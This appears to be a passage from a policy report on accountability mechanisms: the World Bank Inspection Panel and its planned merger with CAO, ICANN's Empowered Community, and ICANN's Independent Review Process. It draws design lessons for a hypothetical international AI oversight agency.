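If the Panel recommends an investigation, the Board must authorize it without judging the merits, and may discuss only technical points of eligibility. This rule makes it harder for borrowing governments, which have seats on the Board, to block an embarrassing inquiry. The Panel's three members each serve a single five-year term and can never work for the World Bank Group again, so they have little reason to please management. However, the Bank's president, who leads management, nominates them.

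Investigators can question any member of staff and see all relevant records, but they need the borrowing country's consent to inspect a site. After they report, management writes an action plan, consults the complainants and gets the borrower's agreement to anything the borrower must do. The Board then decides whether to approve the plan. The Panel may report on whether management consulted people properly, but the Board may not ordinarily ask the Panel whether the plan would repair the harm.

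Management also reports on its own progress twice a year, according to the Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). Since 2020, the Panel has been able to propose independent verification in riskier cases. It first did so in fiscal year 2025, for a coastal protection project in Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

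### Mediation, the ombudsman and the merger

The Dispute Resolution Service also dates from the September 2020 reforms, which the Board approved after a long deadlock (Devex, *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*). Mediation lets complainants bargain directly for what they want, such as land or cash. But a signed agreement closes the case, so the public never learns whether the Bank broke its rules. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) criticized making complainants wait to choose mediation until the Panel has recommended an investigation and the Board has authorized it.

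Complaints about the Bank's private-sector arms go to a separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), set up in 1999. It covers the IFC, the defendant in the Jam case, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risk. CAO has simpler eligibility rules than the Panel and offers both mediation and investigation. It can also recommend remedies, monitor action plans and open cases itself, as it did in September 2020 over Bridge International Academies, a school operator in Kenya.

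These differences probably help explain CAO's heavier caseload. The Task Force counted 46 open cases at CAO in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with ten at the Panel and four at the Dispute Resolution Service. CAO (2025) reported that IFC's action plans had adopted 88% of its compliance recommendations that year. The Panel has no comparable figure because it makes no recommendations on remedies.

In January 2025 the Bank's Board made the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service parallel units that report to it separately. On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge both with the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) into a single mechanism under one director general (World Bank, 2026). The new mechanism will report to the boards and remain independent of management. Until the merger, the existing offices were to continue under their current rules.

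The Task Force had found no crisis in any of the three offices. It traced the most serious weaknesses to the Panel's restrictive rules and to the late offer of mediation. A merger alone would not fix either problem. The boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new mechanism's policies, and promised "non-regression", meaning the new rules should be no weaker than the old ones.

Critics doubt that promise. In Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), campaign groups warned that the option they expected the Board to consider would in effect eliminate the Panel as an independent investigator. The Bretton Woods Project objected that the boards published the Task Force's final report only after voting. More than 50 groups asked for a role in choosing the new director general. CAO's policy already gives civil society a role in choosing CAO's head. The Bank Information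 Center's *Statement on WBG Boards Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) accused the Board of undermining CAO's findings while it planned the merger.

The way the Bank made the change shows a weakness in the Panel's position, whatever the new rules turn out to be. The Panel exists under a Board resolution, not the Bank's founding treaty, so the Board that approves the projects people complain about can also rewrite the Panel's powers or replace it.

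### What complainants received at Olkaria

The Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, which the World Bank and the European Investment Bank (EIB) financed, forced an indigenous Maasai community to move. *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025), a study by Accountability Counsel, which advises complainants, reports that people had trouble getting water, sending their children to school and making a living after the move. They complained to the Panel, which investigated and found several deficiencies in the resettlement. They then entered mediation with both banks, and World Bank management drew up an action plan.

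Management later reported that it had completed every action. It said the commitments of KenGen, the power company that carried out the project, fell outside the plan and the Bank's oversight. In its final report, management cited five new houses for families left out of the original resettlement.

Community members told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed resettlement, which would mean the houses covered just over a third of them. They also said the houses were inadequate and alleged that the company had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say it had kept its promises. They said they were still waiting for benefits and compensation more than ten years after the move. The Panel had no authority to go back and check these claims against management's account.

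The process can take several years. The Panel registered the Togo complaint in September 2021 and one about a road in Bolivia in January 2023, and in March 2026 the Task Force listed both action plans as still in progress. According to the Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, the Panel traced harm in Bolivia to management's failure to follow its own policies, but communities continued to report that they had received no redress.

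### How many complaints lead to a remedy

The Panel has received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is about six a year. Most do not lead to an investigation. By its 25th anniversary, the Panel had received 128 complaints and was conducting its 36th investigation, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*, so about 28% of complaints had led to one. The Panel sometimes accepts management's proposed solution instead of investigating, as it did in a case about forced labour in Uzbekistan, so a complaint that stops early has not necessarily failed.

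Accountability Counsel examined a much larger group, all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms up to the end of 2022. Its researchers searched public documents for commitments (explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct or prevent harm) and recorded whether anyone had reported them complete. They also held 45 interviews about 25 complaints. The table covers the closed cases but excludes those of the EIB, which published too little about its outcomes.

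| Stage | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,796 | 100% |
| Found eligible | 448 | 25% |
| Led to at least one commitment | 255 | 14% |
| Had at least one commitment reported complete | 174 | 10% |

The study gives two figures for the share of eligible complaints that led to a completed commitment, 31% in its summary and 43% in its main text. On either figure, most eligible complainants got nothing that a bank publicly recorded as finished. The true success rate could be higher, because the researchers left out informal settlements, and the Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it. It could also be lower, because the study counts one completed commitment as a success even if it was only a training course for staff.

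Most complaints fail early, but more than 80% of those that completed mediation or an investigation produced at least one commitment. *Charting the path of every single complaint* (Tsutsui, 2024) also found large barriers to entry but a high chance of success for complaints that get past them. Simpler entry rules might therefore help more people than better investigations would, although some of the extra complaints would be weaker.

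Investigations mostly change how banks work, while mediation more often gives complainants a remedy they can use.

| Type of commitment | Total | Main source | Number from that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a bank's procedures | 176 | Investigation | 169 |
| Guidance notes and manuals | 94 | Investigation | 93 |
| Cash compensation | 69 | Mediation | 50 |
| Community infrastructure | 38 | Mediation | 25 |
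| Housing | 11 | Mediation | 9 |

Commitments made after Panel cases are recorded as completed more often (69%, or 284 of 412) than those made after CAO cases (50%, or 277 of 553). Excluding commitments that are still planned or in progress narrows the gap to 73% for the Panel and 67% for CAO. The remaining gap may reflect who checks the commitments, because CAO monitors implementation itself, whereas Panel cases depend mainly on management's reports. In Nepal, a villager told Accountability Counsel that one person had received 20,000 rupees in aid, although the records showed 2 million.

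### Whether complaint panels do more harm than good

One objection is that fear of a complaint makes staff avoid useful but difficult projects. Grant and Keohane expected something like this with large dams. Gutiérrez and Berry (2026) show in *Beyond Remedies* that complaints have helped to delay, suspend or end projects, which they regard as a benefit when the harm would have been irreversible. But Accountability Counsel found only three formal cancellations and three temporary suspensions among about 900 completed commitments. So complaints probably don't often stop projects already under way, but these figures don't count the projects that staff never proposed. A manager may be very cautious about even a small risk of an investigation if it could damage their career.

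Critics also suspect that the panels exist to protect the banks. The Task Force's draft gives some support to this suspicion. It says that complaint mechanisms benefit the Bank by contributing to its reputation and playing an "important role" in supporting its legal immunities. This doesn't show that the Panel is a sham, since an institution can have selfish reasons for creating a useful procedure. But a bank can get much of that benefit merely by having a procedure, and remedies cost extra. Its interest in accountability may therefore weaken after the findings appear, when the Panel has least power.

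The evidence best supports a third criticism, that the panels deliver findings without redress. Even so, most of the people Accountability Counsel interviewed said they would file a complaint again. Some had few alternatives, and some mainly wanted to spare other communities the same treatment, which a change in bank procedure may do. Mediation can also bring substantial redress. In Haiti, for example, farmers displaced by an industrial park complained to the Inter-American Development Bank on behalf of more than 400 families. By 2025, more than 50 families had received replacement land, and hundreds more had received training or equipment.

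These results justify keeping such panels, but not the Bank's practice of letting management assess its own corrective work. The Panel could verify every action plan without gaining the power to give orders, and the Board would then at least know when a promised remedy had failed.

### What an AI agency would need to copy the Panel

A complaints panel for an AI agency would need specific written policies against which to judge the agency's conduct. Suppose the agency's rules required it to test every large model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and staff approved a model without running the test. The panel could establish the breach from the agency's records. If the agency had only a general duty to promote safety, the panel would have to decide for itself what safety required, and the agency could dismiss its finding as a difference of opinion.

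A requirement to write policies could also tempt staff to write weak ones. The Inspection Panel cannot apply the Bank's guidance notes, so if staff moved a strict requirement from a policy into a guidance note, affected people could no longer complain to the Panel that the Bank had broken it. An AI agency could close this gap by letting reviewers apply any standard it has publicly committed to meet.

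The definition of an affected person would be harder to adapt. People near a dam can usually tell that the project has harmed them, and they live in the country that borrowed the money. But if criminals used a carelessly approved AI model to steal $20 each from a million people in 40 countries, few victims could trace the theft to the model, and none would have much reason to spend months on a complaint. The agency could also argue that the criminals would otherwise have used a different model, so its approval had made nobody worse off under the Panel's test.

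As with review by national courts, developers would have the advantage, because a company whose model the agency had halted would know exactly what it had lost. If the agency copied the Panel's rules on who can complain, changing them only to allow complaints from single companies, most complaints would probably accuse it of being too strict, even if it was more often too lax.

The agency could correct for this by letting consumer groups and independent researchers complain about a serious breach of its policies without naming a victim. Rival developers might abuse such a rule to attack each other's approvals, but requiring complainants to identify a specific breach would filter out many weak complaints. Reviewers should also be able to open cases themselves, as CAO can, because some victims will never learn that the agency contributed to their loss. Proof of personal harm would still matter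 for compensation, but the agency should not require it before reviewers check whether staff followed the rules.

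## Stakeholder control: ICANN's Empowered Community

ICANN coordinates the names and numbers that let computers find one another on the internet. Five groups from outside its board, known together as the Empowered Community, can block changes to its bylaws, reject its budget and remove its directors. They can dismiss the whole board, whereas the World Bank's Inspection Panel can only report to the Bank's Board. Dismissal requires most of the five groups to agree, however, and in ten years they appear never to have overruled ICANN's board.

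### The end of the US contract

ICANN coordinates the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. It also allocates blocks of internet addresses to regional registries and keeps lists of the codes that internet protocols use. Engineers call these tasks the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit it to this technical mission and give it no general power to regulate website content.

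Until October 2016, ICANN carried out the IANA functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The US government could attach conditions to the contract and, in principle, give the work to another organization. Many other governments objected to one country having this role in a worldwide network.

In 2014 the United States announced that it would give up the contract, a change known as the IANA stewardship transition. It ruled out handing its role to other governments, so the internet's users, companies and engineers had to design a replacement. Without one, ICANN's board would have answered mainly to the courts and to officials in California, where ICANN is incorporated.

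A working group drawn from across ICANN's community negotiated the new arrangement. In February 2015 it received *A Proposal for Creation of “Community Veto” Process* (CircleID, 2015), which would let a "presently unempowered" community veto key board decisions and recall directors. By November, a negotiating draft, *Annex 02* (ICANN, 2015), required a group to win at least one other group's support before a dispute could go to a public forum.

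The negotiators also had to choose a legal form. Making the community ICANN's sole member would have given it the broad rights that California law grants to members of a non-profit. According to BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members*, the negotiators deliberately rejected this design in the final settlement and made the Empowered Community the "sole designator", the only body entitled to appoint directors. The community's other powers come from the bylaws, which the board adopted on 27 May 2016 (ICANN, 2016) and which took effect on 1 October, when the contract ended.

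### The five groups and their powers

The Empowered Community is a non-profit association under California law. It has no staff, directors or property, and its legal address is ICANN's office. It can still sue ICANN to enforce its rights, and ICANN has agreed not to dispute its standing as a legal person. Each of the five groups has one vote and decides how to cast it under its own procedures.

| Group | Whom it brings together | Directors it nominates |
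|---|---|---|
| Address Supporting Organization | Regional registries that distribute internet addresses | 2 |
| Country Code Names Supporting Organization | Managers of national domains such as .fr | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization | Domain companies, other businesses and non-commercial users | 2 |
| At-Large Advisory Committee | Volunteers who speak for individual users | 1 (chosen by the wider At-Large Community) |
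| Governmental Advisory Committee | Governments | 0 |

A separate Nominating Committee picks eight more directors, and ICANN's president holds the sixteenth seat. The Empowered Community formally appoints all the directors except the president, but the bylaws require it to accept each nominee. However, it may later remove a director for any reason.

A standard bylaw amendment by the board takes effect unless the community rejects it, but a fundamental amendment, such as one that changes ICANN's mission or accountability rules, needs the community's approval. Any sale of all or nearly all of ICANN's assets also needs its approval. The table gives the main thresholds in the 2023 bylaws.

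| Decision | Groups needed to reach a forum | Groups that must support it | Most groups that may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a standard bylaw amendment | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a fundamental amendment or asset sale | None (the board's proposal starts the process) | 3 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | 2 | 3 | 1 |
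| Remove a director whom one of the groups chose | 1 | That group alone, by a three-quarters majority | Not applicable |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 | 1 |

These powers are more secure than the Inspection Panel's, because ICANN's board cannot change the thresholds without the community's approval. But according to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), the community also needs the board to approve every bylaw amendment, by a two-thirds majority for standard provisions and three-quarters for fundamental ones.

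### From a petition to a decision

After the board approves a budget, an individual has 21 days to persuade one of the five groups to accept a petition against it. The petition must rest on a significant issue that somebody raised during public comment on the draft budget, so a group that ignored the consultation cannot easily surprise the board with a new objection. The petitioning group then has until seven days after the petition period ends to win a second group's support.

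If the petition goes forward, ICANN holds a community forum within 21 days, where directors and staff answer questions. The forum has no decision-making power. The groups then have another 21 days to support the petition, object to it or abstain, and silence counts as abstention. The whole process can take 70 days.

If the community rejects the budget, ICANN's chief financial officer sets a caretaker budget. This still pays for staff, offices and existing obligations, but excludes the spending that led to the rejection. The community can therefore block a disputed project without putting the root zone at risk. The IAEA's Statute provides no such fallback for its members.

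### A worked example: recalling the board

Recalling the board follows the same timetable but requires support from more groups. If the generic-names group accepted a petition, two other groups would have to support it before a forum could take place, and at least one session of that forum would have to be face to face. Under guidelines drafted by the GNSO (2019), the generic-names group's council votes once on whether to accept the petition and again on whether to support the recall.

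| Groups entitled to vote | Support | Object | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 0 | 0 | Board removed |
| All five | 4 | 1 | 0 | Board removed |
| All five | 4 | 0 | 1 | Board removed |
| All five | 3 | 0 | 2 | Board stays |
| Four, without governments | 3 | 1 | 0 | Board removed |
| Four, without governments | 3 | 0 | 1 | Board removed |
| Four, without governments | 2 | 0 | 2 | Board stays |

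Any two groups can therefore block a recall of the board by abstaining. If the governments' committee abstains, all four of the other groups must support the recall, so each of them has a veto.

The last three rows of the table apply when the governments' committee loses its vote. If the committee's consensus advice to the board was a material factor in a decision, the committee may not vote on a challenge to that decision. This stops governments from shaping a decision and then helping to protect it. Any threshold of four then falls to three. For a recall, the committee loses its vote only if a panel in ICANN's Independent Review Process has found that the board broke the bylaws or articles of incorporation while following the committee's advice.

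A successful recall would remove 15 directors at once. Each has signed a conditional resignation, so they would have little legal ground for staying. But the community must name interim replacements when it delivers the recall notice, so its groups would have to recruit up to 15 qualified people while still arguing about the recall. Permanent successors must follow within 120 days. Until then, the interim board would have to consult the community before replacing the president or changing ICANN's strategy, except in an emergency.

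### What the community has done since 2016

The community has approved every fundamental amendment put to a vote and has never rejected a standard one, according to ICANN's October 2025 account and its correspondence log for 2026. It also appears never to have rejected a budget, removed a director or recalled the board. The table shows its main uses of the formal procedures, apart from the yearly appointment of directors.

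| Date | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | First community forum, on moving requests for reconsideration to a new board committee | The change took effect |
| January 2025 | Vote on excluding individual grants from two of ICANN's complaint procedures | Approved |
| June 2025 | Users' committee petitioned against the postponement of an accountability review | Reviews were still on hold in October |
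| June 2026 | Users' committee petitioned to reject a pause in ICANN's reviews | No other group supported it |
| July 2026 | Vote on two amendments about oversight of the IANA functions | Four groups in favour, governments abstaining |

Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes the first forum, and NRO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* announced the 2025 petition. Community control does not always increase accountability. In the January 2025 vote, the groups used their power to approve an amendment that exempted one kind of decision from complaints.

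The June 2026 petition is the best evidence of how the process works when a group objects. The board had approved a bylaws amendment for a temporary "pause and reset mechanism" for some of ICANN's periodic reviews (NRO, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026). The users' committee had earlier drafted a comment saying that such a step should remain exceptional (ICANN At-Large, *Standard Bylaws Amendment*, 2026). On 1 June, the last day for petitions, the committee asked the other four groups to help reject the amendment.

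According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*, the country-code group declined to support the petition after considering comments from domain managers. The address group declined because the regional registries' communities had not expressed support. ICANN's *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* records that no group had supported the petition by the deadline, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process on 9 June. The process never reached a forum, where the board would have had to defend the amendment.

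Two days later the community did hold a forum, on the amendments it would approve in July. The transcript (ICANN, 2026) shows that only two people spoke besides the moderators, an ICANN lawyer and the board chair. One of them, Avri Doria, welcomed the process but mentioned having been part of "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community.

### Why the community so rarely overrules the board

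One explanation is that the community's groups were content. Many of the amendments since 2016 began as the community's own recommendations, so the groups had little reason to reject them. ICANN also consults the public before its board approves an amendment. In 2024 it dropped a proposal about when community groups could exclude matters from its accountability mechanisms, because few commenters supported the change.

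That case would also fit deterrence, since a board that expects to lose a vote has good reason to drop the proposal first. But ICANN might have dropped it anyway. Stronger evidence for deterrence would be a proposal that the board wanted to pursue but withdrew after one of the groups threatened a petition.

The process may also be too difficult. In 2026, the users' committee failed to meet even the lowest threshold, which required just one ally among four groups. It started late and left the others only a week to consult their members, but the country-code group did consult and still declined. The attempt seems to have failed more because of disagreement or indifference than because of the procedure. A recall would be much harder, and nobody can tell from mostly uncontroversial amendments whether the groups could manage one in a crisis.

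Another reason is that the powers do not cover many of the decisions people care about most. The community can reject the budget, but it has no vote on individual contracts, even those that affect millions of websites, as the proposed sale of .org showed.

### The .org sale

In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, agreed to sell the organization that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. Many charities use .org addresses, and critics feared the new owner would raise prices. The sale needed ICANN's consent under the .org registry contract.

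The Empowered Community could not veto the sale because its power over asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets, and .org's operator was a separate organization. The groups could ask for information, seek reconsideration of the board's decision or threaten to remove directors. The address group asked to inspect ICANN's records to judge whether it might need to use its community powers. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* observed that ICANN had wide latitude to frustrate the request, and could even insist that somebody read the documents at its Los Angeles headquarters.

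In April 2020 California's attorney general, who oversees non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale. ICANN refused its consent later that month. The timing suggests that the intervention influenced the decision, although many charities and internet groups had also opposed the deal. Directors may also have considered the possibility of a recall.

In the best-known dispute since the transition, the most visible outside pressure came from an official who answers to voters in one US state. Critics of the sale had good reason to welcome it, but a less careful official could use the same legal authority against a decision that most of the world's internet users supported.

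### Whether the community stands for internet users

ICANN once planned to give users a more direct role. InternetNews' *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics*, from ICANN's early years, describes a membership organization whose "at large" members would elect some of the board. Today ICANN has no members. BTW Media's *Sixteen Voting Directors and the Scale of Global Claims* points out that appointing directors through the Empowered Community is not a worldwide election. Once appointed, directors are trustees in Grant and Keohane's terms, because they must serve ICANN's interests as they see them and may not act as delegates of the group that nominated them.

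Individual users have one vote in five through the users' committee, and the At-Large Community chooses one of the 16 directors. They have more influence through the Nominating Committee, which picks half the board. Five of its 18 voting delegates come from the users' committee and one from non-commercial groups. Domain companies, internet providers, other businesses and trademark interests have six between them. The other six come from governments, technical bodies, and the address and country-code groups. The formal balance is fair, but it depends on volunteers with time for a specialized organization.

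Money affects who can take part. Members of the Nominating Committee receive only their expenses. ICANN's budget supports the five groups' work, which makes participation cheaper but also means that ICANN helps fund its own overseers. A registry can pay an employee to follow ICANN's work. A person who only pays $15 a year for a domain name has little reason to read a proposed amendment, let alone organize a petition against it.

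Language is another barrier. Directors and Nominating Committee delegates must be able to work in English, and the June 2026 forum offered interpretation only in Spanish and French. ICANN requires at least one director from each of five world regions and allows no more than five from any one region, not counting the president. This prevents one region from dominating the board, but it doesn't ensure that directors understand the concerns of people at home who have never heard of ICANN.

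Defenders of the system can argue that engineers and companies can protect most users' main interest without an election, because ICANN's job is narrow and almost everyone wants addresses to work reliably. This argument is persuasive for the security of the root zone, but less so for prices or privacy, where what helps a domain company may hurt its customers. The Empowered Community is better understood as a council of the people who run and closely follow the domain name system, with a minority voice for everyone else.

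### Who would fill the five seats for AI

The founders of an AI agency could give power over its board to a similar association. Choosing the member groups would be harder, because ICANN's groups already had established roles in running or advising on the internet's naming system. A close copy might look like this.

| ICANN group | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names | AI developers and their business customers | A few large companies could control the vote |
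| Addresses | Cloud companies and operators of data centres | Some also develop AI or invest in developers |
| Country codes | National AI safety institutes | They answer to their governments |
| Individual users | Consumer groups, unions and civil society | No agreed way to choose representatives |
| Governments | Governments | They would probably want more than one vote |

This design would give industry and governments two seats each, so either could block a recall of the board or the rejection of a budget, which would take four votes. A better arrangement would put developers and cloud companies in one group and safety institutes and governments in another. The two free seats could go to independent researchers and to a panel of ordinary people chosen by lot, which would give a voice to people no existing organization represents. The researchers' funding and access to models could not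 depend on the developers' goodwill, or industry could in practice control a second seat again.

Governments might refuse to let private groups dismiss the leaders of an agency that handled military secrets or could halt a national champion's work. They might accept narrower powers, such as removing individual directors for serious misconduct or forcing an independent review. Even the power to recall the whole board would be too slow to correct a mistaken halt. ICANN's process can take ten weeks, and it replaces the board without reversing its decisions.

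The agency's legal form would matter as much as the choice of stakeholder groups. The Empowered Community can go to court because ICANN is an ordinary corporation under California law. A treaty organization would normally be immune from lawsuits, so its leaders could ignore a vote to remove them unless the treaty let the groups bring a case before a tribunal whose rulings bound the agency.

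## Independent review of decisions: whether ICANN's panels bind its board

People and companies that say ICANN harmed them by breaking its own rules can take their case to three outside arbitrators through the Independent Review Process. Under the bylaws that took effect in 2016, the arbitrators' findings bind ICANN's board, but the arbitrators can only recommend what the board should do about a breach. In disputes over the .web domain and over price caps for .org and .info, the board lost, reconsidered and reached the same result.

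### Advice, findings of breach and replacement decisions

Reviewers may have one of three levels of power over an organization's decisions. They may give advice, which the organization must consider but can reject. They may make a binding finding that the organization broke its rules, but leave it to choose a new course within them. Or they may replace the decision with their own.

Suppose an AI agency denies a developer a licence for a model without holding the hearing its rules require. If reviewers could only advise, the agency could keep the denial and hold no hearing. If their findings were binding, the agency would have to hold the hearing, but it might then deny the licence again. If reviewers could replace the agency's decision with their own, they could grant the licence themselves.

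### How a case proceeds

BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen* points out that most of ICANN's accountability channels let people speak but do not put ICANN before a neutral tribunal. The Independent Review Process does, and ICANN's bylaws allow any person, company or group to file a claim if a breach of the bylaws or articles of incorporation has directly harmed them. Claims may concern actions or failures to act by the board, a single director or the staff. The Empowered Community counts as affected by everything ICANN does. The process excludes claims about internet addresses, protocol codes and the assignment of country domains.

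The bylaws encourage the two sides to hold private talks first. A claimant who does not take part in them in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's legal fees. If the talks fail, the claimant and ICANN each choose one arbitrator from a Standing Panel, and those two choose the third. The three decide by majority.

The arbitrators examine the facts afresh instead of deferring to the board's view. But where a claim concerns the directors' fiduciary duties (their legal duties of care and loyalty to ICANN), they may not overrule a reasonable business judgement. A claimant therefore has a better chance of showing that the board skipped a required step than that it made a poor choice.

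ICANN pays the arbitrators and the administrative costs. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, although the arbitrators can shift costs to a party whose claim or defence was frivolous or abusive. For a small charity, legal fees may well exceed the costs ICANN covers. The bylaws commit ICANN only to "seek to establish means" of helping non-profits that could not otherwise take part.

A claimant can also ask an emergency arbitrator to preserve the status quo while the case continues. The claimant must show that waiting would cause harm that no later remedy could repair, that the case is likely to succeed or raises serious questions, and that the balance of hardship tips "decidedly" in the claimant's favour. The text is unclear about whether the arbitrator can order a stay of ICANN's decision. One clause lists a stay among the available forms of relief, but it refers back to another that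 lets the arbitrators only "recommend" one.

The bylaws set a target of six months from filing to ruling, but nobody may bring a claim because a panel has missed the target.

### How the rulings became binding

ICM Registry brought the first case in June 2008, after ICANN's board rejected its application to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. In February 2010 the panel ruled for ICM by two votes to one. The board had already found in 2005 that ICM met the criteria, according to the *Declaration of the Independent Review Panel* (2010), published by the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), which administers the cases. The majority held that reopening the 2005 finding was inconsistent with neutral, objective and fair policy.

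The panel also concluded that its holdings were "advisory in nature" and that the board's decisions deserved no deference, as quoted by Tonkin (2010) in *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx*. ICANN could therefore have ignored the ruling, but in June 2010 the board accepted specific findings and ordered follow-up work, according to ICANN (2010), and ICM eventually got its domain. The board had a strong reason to comply, because this was the first ruling ever made against it and rejecting it would have suggested that the process was worthless.

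DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA) applied to run .africa, but ICANN's board stopped processing the application after its committee of governments objected. DCA filed a case, and in 2014 the panel held that both its procedural ruling and its future ruling on the merits were "binding on the Parties", according to *Panel interprets Declarations as binding on the .Africa IRP* on DomainingAfrica, a site that favoured DCA. ICANN had argued that the panel had no authority to decide this.

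In July 2015 the panel ruled for DCA. ICANN's *Independent Review Panel Finds in Favor of DCA Trust* (2015) reported the panel's concern that the governments had given no reasons for their advice and that ICANN had not asked for any. The panel recommended that ICANN resume its evaluation of the application. A week later the board resumed it, kept .africa out of the root zone in the meantime and agreed to reimburse $198,046 in costs, according to BTW Media. But the ruling did not decide the result of the resumed evaluation, and DCA never got .africa.

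Two panels had now disagreed about whether their decisions bound the board. The 2016 bylaws settled the question by calling the process "final, binding arbitration" and making its decisions binding "to the extent allowed by law". The board must still affirm or reject each decision in public, with reasons, but the decision stands either way. If the board rejects a decision without having won an appeal against it, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it, and the court is not supposed to decide the facts or the law again. Courts can enforce these decisions because ICANN is a corporation without the UN's legal immunity.

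### The .web dispute

Seven applicants sought the .web domain in 2012. Nu Dotco (NDC), one of the seven, won the auction in 2016 with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, had secretly provided the money. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that NDC had broken the application and auction rules by hiding the arrangement, and that ICANN had failed to enforce those rules. Afilias filed for independent review in 2018.

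In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by moving towards a contract with NDC without first deciding whether the deal with Verisign was allowed. It recommended that ICANN sign no contract until the board had "considered and pronounced upon" the deal, according to Murphy (2022), in *Battle for .web “far from over”, says Afilias lawyer*. The panel did not disqualify NDC or give .web to Afilias, but it ordered ICANN to pay $450,000 towards legal fees and $479,458 in costs.

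Afilias asked the panel to reconsider. In December 2021 the panel refused and penalized Afilias for making the request, according to Verisign's account in CircleID, *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias, Clears the Way for ICANN to Decide .web* (2021). The board took another 16 months to decide, on 30 April 2023, that NDC had not broken the rules, and it told staff to continue processing the application. No director objected. Domain Incite found it hard to work out the board's reasons.

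In CircleID's *Will Altanovo's Maneuvering Continue to Delay* (2023), Verisign complained that Afilias, by then called Altanovo, took the first steps towards a second case less than a day after ICANN published the decision. In its formal request, Altanovo (2023) argued that ICANN was still in breach and described Verisign as ICANN's largest source of revenue. If Altanovo is right about the revenue, the board had a financial reason to keep Verisign satisfied, although this does not prove that its decision was wrong.

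No panel ruled on the second case. On 22 July 2026 Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root zone after the "successful resolution" of all disputes, on confidential terms. Murphy (2026), in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, inferred that Verisign had paid Altanovo to withdraw. Registration is due to open to trademark holders first, on 10 December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Verisign to open initial batch of .web registrations on 10 December*.

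The settlement matters beyond the two companies because it kept the second panel from deciding whether a board that had broken the rules could cure the breach by approving the same deal itself. The parties had a strong reason to settle before the panel ruled, since the answer was worth a great deal of money to them, and other internet users could not stop them.

### The price-cap case

In 2019 ICANN renewed the contracts for .org, .info and .biz without the clauses that had limited price rises. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, filed a case in February 2020. In December 2022 the panel ruled partly in Namecheap's favor, only on points of procedure. It found that ICANN had not renewed the .org and .info contracts openly, that staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board, and that ICANN had skipped steps meant to protect the public interest. The panel rejected a claim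 of discrimination and held that the .biz claims were filed too late.

Namecheap wanted the price caps back, but the panel said that it had no power to order this and that it had "no expertise or experience" of ICANN's internal operations beyond what the parties had shown it. The panel recommended that the board consider hiring an economist to study whether .org and .info had enough market power to justify caps.

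The board hired an economist. According to ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2024), he noted that four years after the price caps ended, the wholesale price of .org had not risen and that of .info had risen no faster than the old limit allowed. He concluded that competition was restraining both prices. Namecheap objected that the study lacked a proper market analysis, and that the operators were probably waiting for the litigation to end before they raised prices. The economist answered these points in a second report. In November 2024 the board decided to leave the contracts without caps.

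Namecheap had meanwhile sued in Los Angeles, and in February 2025 the court upheld the panel's findings, so the promise of enforcement in court was at least partly real. But the court refused Namecheap's request to make ICANN approach the operators about price limits, Domain Incite reported. It could enforce only what the panel had decided, and the panel had never decided that the caps should return. Namecheap's second review case ended without a ruling, on undisclosed terms, and each side paid its own costs, according to cctld.ru.

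### What the process has cost and changed

*ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (Murphy, 2024) reports that claimants filed more than 20 cases in the 16 years to September 2024 and describes ICANN's ratio of wins to losses as "not great". The table covers only four prominent cases that claimants won at least in part, so it does not show how often ICANN loses. The dollar figures exclude the cost of ICANN's own lawyers.

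| Case | Filing to main ruling | Ruling to the board's main response | Costs charged to ICANN | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM Registry (.xxx) | 20 months | 4 months | About $475,000 for the panel | ICM got .xxx |
| DCA Trust (.africa) | At least 18 months | 1 week | $198,046 | DCA did not get .africa |
| Afilias (.web) | At least 28 months | 23 months | $929,458 | Verisign got .web |
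| Namecheap (price caps) | About 34 months | Nearly 23 months | An amount set by the panel | No price caps |

The figure for ICM comes from TheDomains' *Report Finds Against ICANN In Denying The .XXX Extension* (2010), which noted that ICM still had to pay its own lawyers.

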